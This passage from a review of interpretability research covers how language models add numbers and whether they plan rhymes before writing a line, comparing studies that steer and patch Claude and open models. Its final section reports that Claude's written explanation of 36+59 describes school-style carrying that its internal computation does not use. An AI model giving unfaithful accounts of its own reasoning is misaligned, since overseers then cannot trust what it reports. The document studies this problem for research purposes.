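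### What the errors show

The accounts are easiest to tell apart when a model gets an answer wrong. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. Most of the wrong digits were off by one.

Wen and colleagues explain this with what they call the carry potential. To calculate it for one column, they divide the sum of the next column to the right by 10, the sum of the one after that by 100, and so on, then add the results. If the next column adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11, the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random noise and then rounds down, so it makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number.

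The error rate did rise near whole numbers and fall between them. The best fit put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05 and explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. With this much noise, the formula gives an error rate of about 34 percent at a carry potential of 0.98, 2 percent at 0.9 and almost zero at 0.5.

Two further tests supported the idea that the carry is the weak point. In the last layer, a small push changed the output digit when the model was near a boundary, but a larger push was needed elsewhere. Wen and colleagues also decoded the column sum and the carry from the model's activity and used them to correct its answers. Replacing the decoded carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while replacing the decoded column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

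A noisy carry and a noisy estimate of the whole sum should produce different mistakes. If a model combines an exact last digit with an estimate of the total, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, its wrong answers should typically be off by ten and need not be more common when the digits nearly produce a carry. Claude made no mistakes on two-digit sums, so those sums can't test this prediction.

A third prediction of the simple clock account is that noise should cause confusion between 9 and 0 as easily as between 4 and 5, because both pairs are neighbours on a circle with period 10. In Qwen3-4B's last layer, the representations of 0 and 9 are far apart, and Wen and colleagues think this makes errors between them unlikely. But the last layer is where the output is selected, so an earlier layer could still use a circle.

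Errors near a carry also occur in much larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined how leading models from 2025 added two long numbers. Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5. One kind was carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying errors were largely consistent with a fixed probability of failure, *p*, at each column that added up to 9 or 10, so a sum with *n* such columns would be right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2 percent, ten such columns would reduce accuracy to about 82 percent.

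The other common mistake was to misalign the digits of the two numbers. Neither noise in the carry nor noise on a clock would cause this, because both accounts start from digits that are already aligned correctly. The way models split long numbers into tokens may be responsible, since these errors often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer.

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the carry account did not transfer. For Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted the error rate on two-digit problems less accurately than a constant rate did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7 percent of the time. By chance, this would happen about 44 percent of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share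 the right digit's parity. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one, as in addition.

The parity result fits a model in which the period 2 signal is more reliable than the others. In the table of cosines, a strong period 2 signal would leave 1, 3, 7 and 9 as the main rivals to 5. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 percent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which solved fewer than 30 percent of the problems. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers. A bag of heuristics with strong parity neurons would produce the same errors as a set of circles with a strong period 2 signal, so distinguishing the two would require examining Qwen's internals.

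## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to look further ahead when writing a rhyming couplet than Gemma 4 12B does when writing out a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

### Why improvisation seemed likely

Language models learn by predicting the next token at every position in a text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) that one could reasonably expect the residual stream at each position to hold only what helps with that prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalises the related intuition that models trained this way are poorly suited to planning.

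But later positions read earlier ones through attention, so changing what the model computes early on can reduce its errors later, and training does make such changes. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call the result pre-caching, which means computing something to help with a later token even though it doesn't help with the next one. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", features computed for the next token that also happen to be useful later.

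To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", so that errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones. In one artificial task, a two-layer network read random numbers and sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can calculate one as each number arrives and add them up later. When the sum was required 10 percent of the time, the normally trained network had an error of 0.016 and the myopic one had an error of 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

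On ordinary text, myopic training did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but it did more harm to the larger Pythia 2.8B. This gave some reason to expect planning in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, though there was little direct evidence. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the Anthropic researchers, says that models could conceivably have done everything they do without representing where a text was going. He calls the poetry result "a pretty big update".

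The second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could improvise by writing most of the line without a particular ending and then looking for a last word that meets both requirements, but by then there might not be one. It could instead plan by choosing one or more possible endings first and then writing a line that leads to one of them. The two strategies should produce different activity inside the model.

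| What researchers can check | Improvisation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the rhyme word | Active near the end of the line | Active before the line begins |
| Changing those features at the line break | Little effect on the rhyme | A different rhyme |
| Words in the middle of the line | Do not depend on the rhyme word | Depend on the rhyme word |

Evidence of planning has to involve specific words, not only the rhyming sound. A model that improvises also needs the sound, and can retrieve it from the first line when it reaches the end of the second. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a circuit in open models that does this.

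### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

According to Anthropic, the researchers expected the model to improvise, using two parallel paths, one to make sure the last word fitted the meaning and the other to make sure it rhymed. Josh Batson, who commissioned the case study, gives the same account in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). He thought the model would get as far as "starving" and only then pick an animal that rhymed with "grab it". This expectation was about this particular task. A member of the team wrote in a comment on a forum copy of Anthropic's summary that they had several hypotheses and had not ruled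 out planning in general.

Contrary to expectation, the attribution graph traced back from "rabbit" shows features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. Features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activate these word features. The word features then feed "say rabbit" features at the last position, which raise the logit of "rabbit". Other features promote words containing an "ab" sound, which matches "grab".

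The line break is the last position before the second line begins, so it may be a convenient place to store a plan. In several other case studies, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the model stores important information at line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. Features for "rabbit" at that position could still have predicted the word without influencing the line, so the researchers intervened on them.

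### Steering at the line break

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit", the other candidate in the graph. This is what one would expect if the model had prepared both words.

When the researchers suppressed the rhyme, the model instead ended the line with "jaguar", Perrigo writes in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, a report for TIME. A jaguar can be starving, so the word still fits the meaning, but it doesn't rhyme. This supports the label the researchers gave the rhyme features.

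Lindsey and colleagues also injected a feature for "green", which they had found at the line break of another poem. The model then wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme with the first. Neither the sound nor the subject of the first line favours "green", so the ending must have come from the injected feature.

If researchers strengthen a word just before the model chooses its next token, they may simply push that word into the output, even if the model had no plan to use it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at this position would be compatible with improvisation. Whether an effect is evidence of planning therefore depends as much on where it occurs as on its size.

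Lindsey and colleagues tested where steering changes the rhyme by intervening at one token position at a time. At each position they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green" and measured the probability of a different last word. Only steering at the line break had an effect, even though injecting "green" closer to the end of the line would have given it a shorter route to the output. One possible reason is that this feature normally responds to the word "green" in a text, including misspellings, and so may not directly promote the word as output.

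The most specific evidence for planning at the line break comes from a single poem. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so at the other positions there was nothing to suppress, and the intervention tested only the injection of "green". Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not report a numerical steering strength. His own experiments on small open models did not reproduce the line-break effect, and the best strength varied 25-fold between setups.

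### Changing the rest of the line

The results so far could also come from a model that stores a rhyme word early but doesn't use it until the last position, so that it doesn't affect the rest of the line.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word "like", three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features appear there and promote other features, usually active before comparisons such as "like a", that help produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". Batson quotes the full line from this intervention as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

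The planned word therefore influences the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as working backward from a goal. That description fits the order of the decisions, although the model still writes from left to right.

They then repeated their interventions at the line break and had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times for each one. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. This result goes further than the test on "like" because it shows that the model can build a complete, grammatical line around a different word.

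In the broadest test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. This figure presumably combines the results for both words, since 70 percent of 25 is not a whole number. Lindsey and colleagues give no rate for the same poems without the injection, but few couplets would end in either word by chance.

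One of the poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to the last word. With "rabbit" injected, it kept the idea of illumination, but the moon lit the path of a lone white rabbit.

In another example, a poem about a bot named Claude gained the line "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. The paper also lists a line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit". Either the count accepted close synonyms or this example should not be on the list. The "hare" ending also suggests that the injected feature represents the idea of a rabbit and not only the word.

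This test makes it unlikely that the carrot couplet was a fluke. It shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can usually write toward a word that the experimenters place at the line break, but not how often the model places one there itself.

### How often the model plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. For the other half, they suggest that the cross-layer transcoder may have no features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

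Both explanations are plausible. Even 30 million features may not include one for every word that could end a line. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. But planning also matters less when the rhyme is easy, because if dozens of common words would fit, the model can probably find one when it reaches the end of the line.

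The true rate of planning could therefore be higher or lower than one half. The transcoder may have missed some plans, and in some poems the features may have been active at the line break but had little influence on the line.

Activation patching doesn't rely on the transcoder, so it could help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could replace the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, then check whether the next line uses that rhyme. Jacopin has done this with Gemma 2 2B, but that model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be, so his result does not settle what happened in the other half of Claude's poems.

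Models may also plan ahead outside poetry. Another reply on the forum copy of Anthropic's summary offers the guess that they do so quite generally, and gives the choice between "a" and "an" as an example. A model that will write "astronomer" has to write "an" first, so predicting the next token sometimes depends on the word after it. This requires looking only one word ahead, which is much easier than preparing the end of a line.

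### From a word to a line

The interventions show that, in the poems shown, features at the line break help determine both the last word and the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the model represents more than one possible ending, and switching the model from one to another changes what it writes. Changing a feature that only predicted the ending would not have this effect.

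It is much less clear how the model turns a target word into a line. The graph for "like" explains one step, in which "rabbit" promotes a comparison. It doesn't explain why the line begins with "His hunger", or how the model makes the line the right length. It also isn't obvious how the model avoids writing "rabbit" before the end of the line. A strong signal for a word could also make the model write that word immediately, and in Jacopin's small models, injecting a signal at the line break usually did.

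Part of the explanation must lie in the attention heads that read the line break from later positions. As with addition, the graph can't show why those heads attended to the line break, because the attention patterns are frozen.

The experiments also leave open how the model decides between candidates, because suppressing "rabbit" only shows what the model writes when that candidate is missing. "Carrot" presumably favours "rabbit" over "habit", but both words could remain possible beyond the line break and into the next line. Once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" would make little sense, so those words may complete the choice.

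We also can't tell from the finished model why training produced this mechanism. The "rabbit" features could be pre-caching, since the rhyme is still several words away. They could also be breadcrumbs, if information about the ending helps the model choose the first word of the line. Rofin and colleagues add a third possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position can also appear at others where it isn't immediately needed.

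## Tests of rhyme planning in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so only Anthropic can repeat the "rabbit" experiment on it. Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models, and their conclusions range from planning in every model they tested to no detectable plan at the line break. The studies disagree partly because they define planning differently and intervene at different tokens.

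### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen argue that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

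Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If ablating that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward but not backward, since it would write "is" whichever city came next.

Both conditions concern causes, whereas several earlier studies relied on probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of a model's activity. In those studies, a probe that could predict a later word counted as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

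The researchers demonstrated the problem with stories in which a model had to introduce an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the model should have switched animals. But every model they patched named the other animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases and usually kept its original one. The wording before the animal wasn't specific to it either. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious.

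### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest case of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, should continue with "an accountant". Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and of the two models in between, the larger did better.

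The smaller models did not fail for lack of knowledge. In a similar task, models had to write "is" or "are" before stating how many animals were left. Models that chose the wrong verb still gave the right number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the attribution graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate "say an" features, which raise the logit of "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. This worked even in the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have an early version of the same mechanism. Boosting random features did not help.

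Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly or through later features. They repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through later features, which is consistent with the graph.

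The mechanism does not extend equally well to other kinds of agreement. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" must match the noun that follows, none of the models wrote "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. Results were better in Chinese, where the noun determines the measure word, a word comparable to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20 percent of cases in the weakest model and 52 percent in the strongest, although this test used only ten sentences.

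### Finding the rhyme near the end of the line

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines they had generated with a model, to keep famous couplets out of the test. Qwen3-14B completed about 60 percent of them with an exact rhyme, or about 80 percent if words that share only a vowel sound also count.

Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen3-14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Much of this line showed little sign of planning. Partway through, "near end of line" features became active and caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads moved over features for the sounds in "stayed", and these promoted "laid".

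Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "near end of line" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words sooner than usual. When they suppressed those features, the same models rhymed less than 20 percent of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sounds at the end of the first line and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is fairly high for models that often fail to rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. But the features represent sounds, not a chosen word, and the heads that find the rhyme read them from the end of the first line. A model could therefore switch rhymes without choosing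 a word in advance.

Steering changed words in the middle of the line. To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the rewritten line suited its new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and rewritten lines, then had the model complete each while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the rewritten line did not set up the new rhyme any better than the original did. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of the rewritten lines.

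The models did some preparation over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in Qwen3-14B, only about 10 percent of the steered texts contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

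### Signs of planning in small models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method needs no transcoder. To move a couplet from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, they add a vector *v* to the residual stream at one token and one layer:

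v = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

The averages come from 85 first lines for each rhyme. The researchers tried the vector at different layers and tokens and kept the combination that worked best. In nearly every model, the steered couplets had the new rhyme about as often as normal couplets had the correct one.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. In every model, the supplied word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at a similar rate. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a natural ending.

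This seems to contradict the finding that rewritten lines do not prepare for the new rhyme, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering toward the new rhyme, so the model had a strong cue to the rhyme whichever second line it was completing. That could hide a modest contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test is probably more sensitive. But it does not show how early the preparation began, because a model that finds the rhyme near the end of the line and then writes "golden light" would also pass.

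Where steering works also matters. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break. The last word sets the rhyme, so steering there may have much the same effect as replacing the word in the poem. Even a model that improvises by looking back at "wing" would change its rhyme if "wing" were represented as something closer to "night".

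Steering toward a particular word was harder than steering toward a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The features in Claude represented specific words. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

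Maar and colleagues also steered models as they answered questions, for instance from "whale" toward "elephant". In all 23 models, this shifted the choice of article in the right direction. The small Qwen3 models that always wrote "a" don't necessarily contradict this, because steering can shift how often a model writes "an" even if the model doesn't choose correctly. The researchers also gave the models two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

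The vector could have changed the article without changing the planned answer. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested the same possibility for verbs. The model was asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, to which it normally replies "there are 3". Steering toward an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never continued with "1". The steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb. The effect was this large on only some prompts.

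### Where a plan is readable and where it acts

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish positions where a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme from positions where changing the model's activity changes the rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

Their probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in many of the models, most clearly in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3, the probe was more accurate at the line break than at the next token, by 0.11 in the 1B model and 0.38 in the 27B model. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to rhyming.

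For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the activity at one token, in every layer, with activity from the other line and sampled 100 completions per model. The table shows the percentage of completions that rhymed with the other line for eight of the models.

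| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B used rhyme information at the line break. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7 percent there, although the probes had found the rhyme at that position in several of them. Those models use the earlier rhyme word itself.

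Ma and Rui patched Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time and found that the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but largely stopped working at about that depth, where patching the line break began to work. The effect of patching the line break peaked at 63 percent in layer 33. Much of the transfer depends on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When the researchers changed only what these heads had read from the last word, 57 percent of completions took the new rhyme. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, as would be expected if the heads can substitute for one another.

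The 63 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. Ma and Rui note that patching might give the line break an influence that it lacks when the model runs normally. In a related experiment, Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, to the last word, or to both. The model could still rhyme and plan fairly well with either one blocked, but not with both blocked. So the line break does seem to contribute when the model runs normally, but the model can also get the rhyme directly from the last word.

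Gemma 3 27B is the closest match to Claude among these models. Steering it at the line break changes the rhyme, and the resulting lines lead up to the new rhyme about as well as lines steered at the last word. No one has yet shown that the model represents a specific word, such as "rabbit", at the line break and builds a whole line toward that word.

### Early commitment in two small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is his term for a model committing to a decision in its early layers and never reversing it.

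He gave the models four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme, then used transcoder features to steer at each token in turn. Steering had a strong effect at only one position, and the first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result. According to a July 2026 correction, that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and steering at the line break did nothing.

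Jacopin also proposes that commitment depends on the number of layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, candidate rhymes appear in the middle layers and fade before the output. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26, they appear at layer 14 and persist. The two models differ in many other ways, and the main causal test used only ten couplets. Skipping Gemma's last four layers eliminated rhymes, but the intact model had rhymed only twice. Skipping only the last two layers raised the count to eight. In the corrected paper, Jacopin calls the idea a hypothesis.

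The first version also claimed that planning is visible only through cross-layer transcoders, because six other methods had failed to redirect Gemma's rhymes. The correction limits the claim to those six methods, since Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes with a simple vector. The position of the intervention probably matters, because Maar and colleagues could steer at the word that sets the rhyme, while Jacopin intervened just before the word that completes it.

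### Three claims about the line break

In his later paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin divides the result from Claude into three claims that researchers can test separately:

- Steering changes the rhyme at only one position.
- That position is the line break, well before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active at the line break before the model writes the line.

Jacopin tested them on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Anthropic had found its features by tracing back from the word the model wrote. Jacopin did not have tools that could do this for these transcoders on his hardware, so he searched for features whose output pointed toward a rhyming word.

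In each of the seven combinations, steering had an effect at only one position. This was the final token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Steering raised the probability of the injected word to 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B, enough to change what the model writes. The probability reached 0.009 in one Qwen3 combination and stayed below 0.00001 in the other four.

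Jacopin also reanalysed 444 combinations of poem and injected feature from his earlier work. In 247 of them, the best position gave the injected word more than ten times its typical probability across the prompt. In all 247, that position was the final token rather than the line break.

### Random features peak in the same place

A reviewer pointed out that the final token might be where steering has the most influence on the next word. To check, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with random ones in the three combinations that had shown the largest effects. In 25 of 30 trials, the random feature also had its strongest effect at the final token, where it promoted whichever word it normally promotes.

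The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence about where a model decides on a rhyme, but its size is more informative. No random feature gave its word a probability above 0.003, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the chosen features in Gemma and Llama. In the Qwen3 combination, the chosen feature was only four times as strong as the best random one, so Jacopin does not count that case as evidence of a specific effect. The peak disappeared when he gave Gemma random weights, so it depends on something the model has learned.

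In Claude, steering worked many tokens before the rhyme and had no effect close to it, so the random controls do not explain that result. But they show that a single sharp peak is not enough to count as a replication, because where the peak falls also matters.

### Writing the whole line

Poems that stop just before the rhyme leave a model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin repeated the experiment with poems that stopped at the last line break. The model then had to write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines, some steered at the line break and some not.

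The steering had a strong effect, but only on the next word. When Jacopin suppressed the features for the poem's own rhyme at the line break and injected "around" there, Gemma 2 2B began the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with the poem's "about".

Steering did not reliably shift Gemma's rhymes. Without steering, 21 of Gemma's 720 lines ended in a word that rhymed with "around", and with steering 38 did, but some of these lines only repeated the injected word. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained it, 17 rhyming lines remained without steering and none with it. He chose this count after seeing the data, but his original measure did not show a reliable effect either.

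He also looked for signs of a plan among all the features active at the line break. The share that pointed toward the coming rhyme was about the same as in the middle of a line, or lower. In Gemma it was zero, compared with 0.28 percent mid-line. This search would have missed features that represent a plan less directly.

### Patching the line break

These tests all depend on transcoder features, so a poor transcoder or a poor choice of features could explain the failures. Jacopin's last experiment didn't use transcoder features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. At the line break in one poem, he replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activity, at every layer, with the activity from the other poem, then let the model write the fourth line.

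The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 percent. The activity at the line break differed between the paired poems, so it contained some information about the preceding word, but Gemma didn't use that information for the rhyme. This agrees with the pattern Ma and Rui found in most of their models. Jacopin could run the test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on poems of this form.

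Jacopin describes the outcome as a boundary condition, not a refutation. In models this small, with these transcoders, steering changes the rhyme only next to the point where the model writes it, so the result is not direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. He considers three interpretations: planning at the line break appears only in larger models, the plan takes a form his features cannot detect, or the small models improvise. The patching result is evidence against a hidden plan at Gemma's line break, but failing to find a plan does not show that the models have none. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but Jacopin withdrew that claim after reviewers objected.

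### Why the results differ

Four explanations could account for the disagreement, and each has some support.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger Qwen3 models are better at "an" and easier to steer to a new rhyme. In Gemma 3, only the 27B model uses the line break. | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B do not use the line break, while Gemma 2 9B does. |
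| Transcoder quality | Jacopin's effects varied more than a millionfold between transcoders. | Patching needs no transcoder, and it also finds nothing at the line break in most models. |
| How researchers chose features | Jacopin's features promote a word immediately, so they may be the wrong ones for testing a plan. | Patching does not depend on chosen features either. |
| Definition of planning | Maar and colleagues accept a rhyme sound as the goal. The Claude study found specific words. | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B gave opposite results on the same test. |

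Different definitions of planning explain much of the gap between "universal" and "not found". Even 1B models plan if planning means that the end of the first line influences the rhyme word and some of the words leading up to it. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku has so far met the stricter definition, which requires a model to store a particular word at the line break and write the whole next line to end on it.

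Transcoders and feature choice clearly affect the steering results. In one Qwen3 combination, the effect rose from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline when Jacopin replaced a single injected feature with another. But neither transcoders nor feature choice can explain why patching fails at the line break in 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested.

Size matters within some families, but it can't be the whole explanation, since a 70B model fails where a 27B model succeeds. Something in Gemma's design or training may lead it to use the line break. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one. This difference in tokenization isn't enough to explain the behavior, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them and do not use the line break.

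Whether a model plans may also depend on the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a case as planning if steering removes a later token from the output and changes the tokens leading up to it. By this standard, Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvisation on a set of programming problems, sometimes from one token to the next. Jacopin found no plan for rhymes in the same model. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with the tasks where planning most reduces their training errors.

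### An experiment that could separate them

Jacopin proposes searching for the smallest model that reproduces the whole Claude result, including the features at the line break. Patching makes this search practical, but existing models also differ in training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. Gemma 3 27B is a better place to start, because patching at the line break is already known to work in that model.

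Researchers could build a transcoder for that model and choose one set of features by tracing back from the rhyme and another by looking for features that promote a rhyming word. They would then steer with each set at the line break. If only the traced features changed the rhyme, the choice of features would explain at least some of Jacopin's negative results. If patching changed the rhyme but neither set of features did, the transcoder would be missing the relevant information.

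The same experiment could test the stricter definition. After patching the line break, researchers could remove the first line of the couplet, cut the second line off at different points and have the model finish it. The model was writing the line toward its ending if the first few words already made the new rhyme more likely, but was preparing a short phrase if the rhyme became more likely only after the last word or two.

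To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need to repeat the patching on models that rhyme well and have the same design and training data. Anthropic could also patch Claude 3.5 Haiku at the last word and at the line break, which would allow the first direct comparison between Claude and the open models.

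## Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Researchers had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the parallel routes it uses for addition and the rhyme words it prepares at a line break, because neither is visible in its output. Asking the model how it got an answer, or reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before or alongside the answer), would be much easier, but this works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared several such texts with attribution graphs and found that some of the texts did not match.

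### How Claude explains 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

This is the method taught in school. The model might have used it here because the question came in a conversation, so the researchers built a new graph for this prompt by tracing back from "95". It contained the same features as the graph for "calc: 36+59=", so the model had again used its two parallel routes.

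The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the explanation also describes carrying and adding the tens digits separately, while the graph instead shows an estimate of the whole sum.

The researchers traced only the answer, so the graph doesn't show how the model produced its explanation about carrying. The model may have had some information about the calculation when it wrote that explanation, but it doesn't seem to have used any.

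### Learning to explain and learning to calculate

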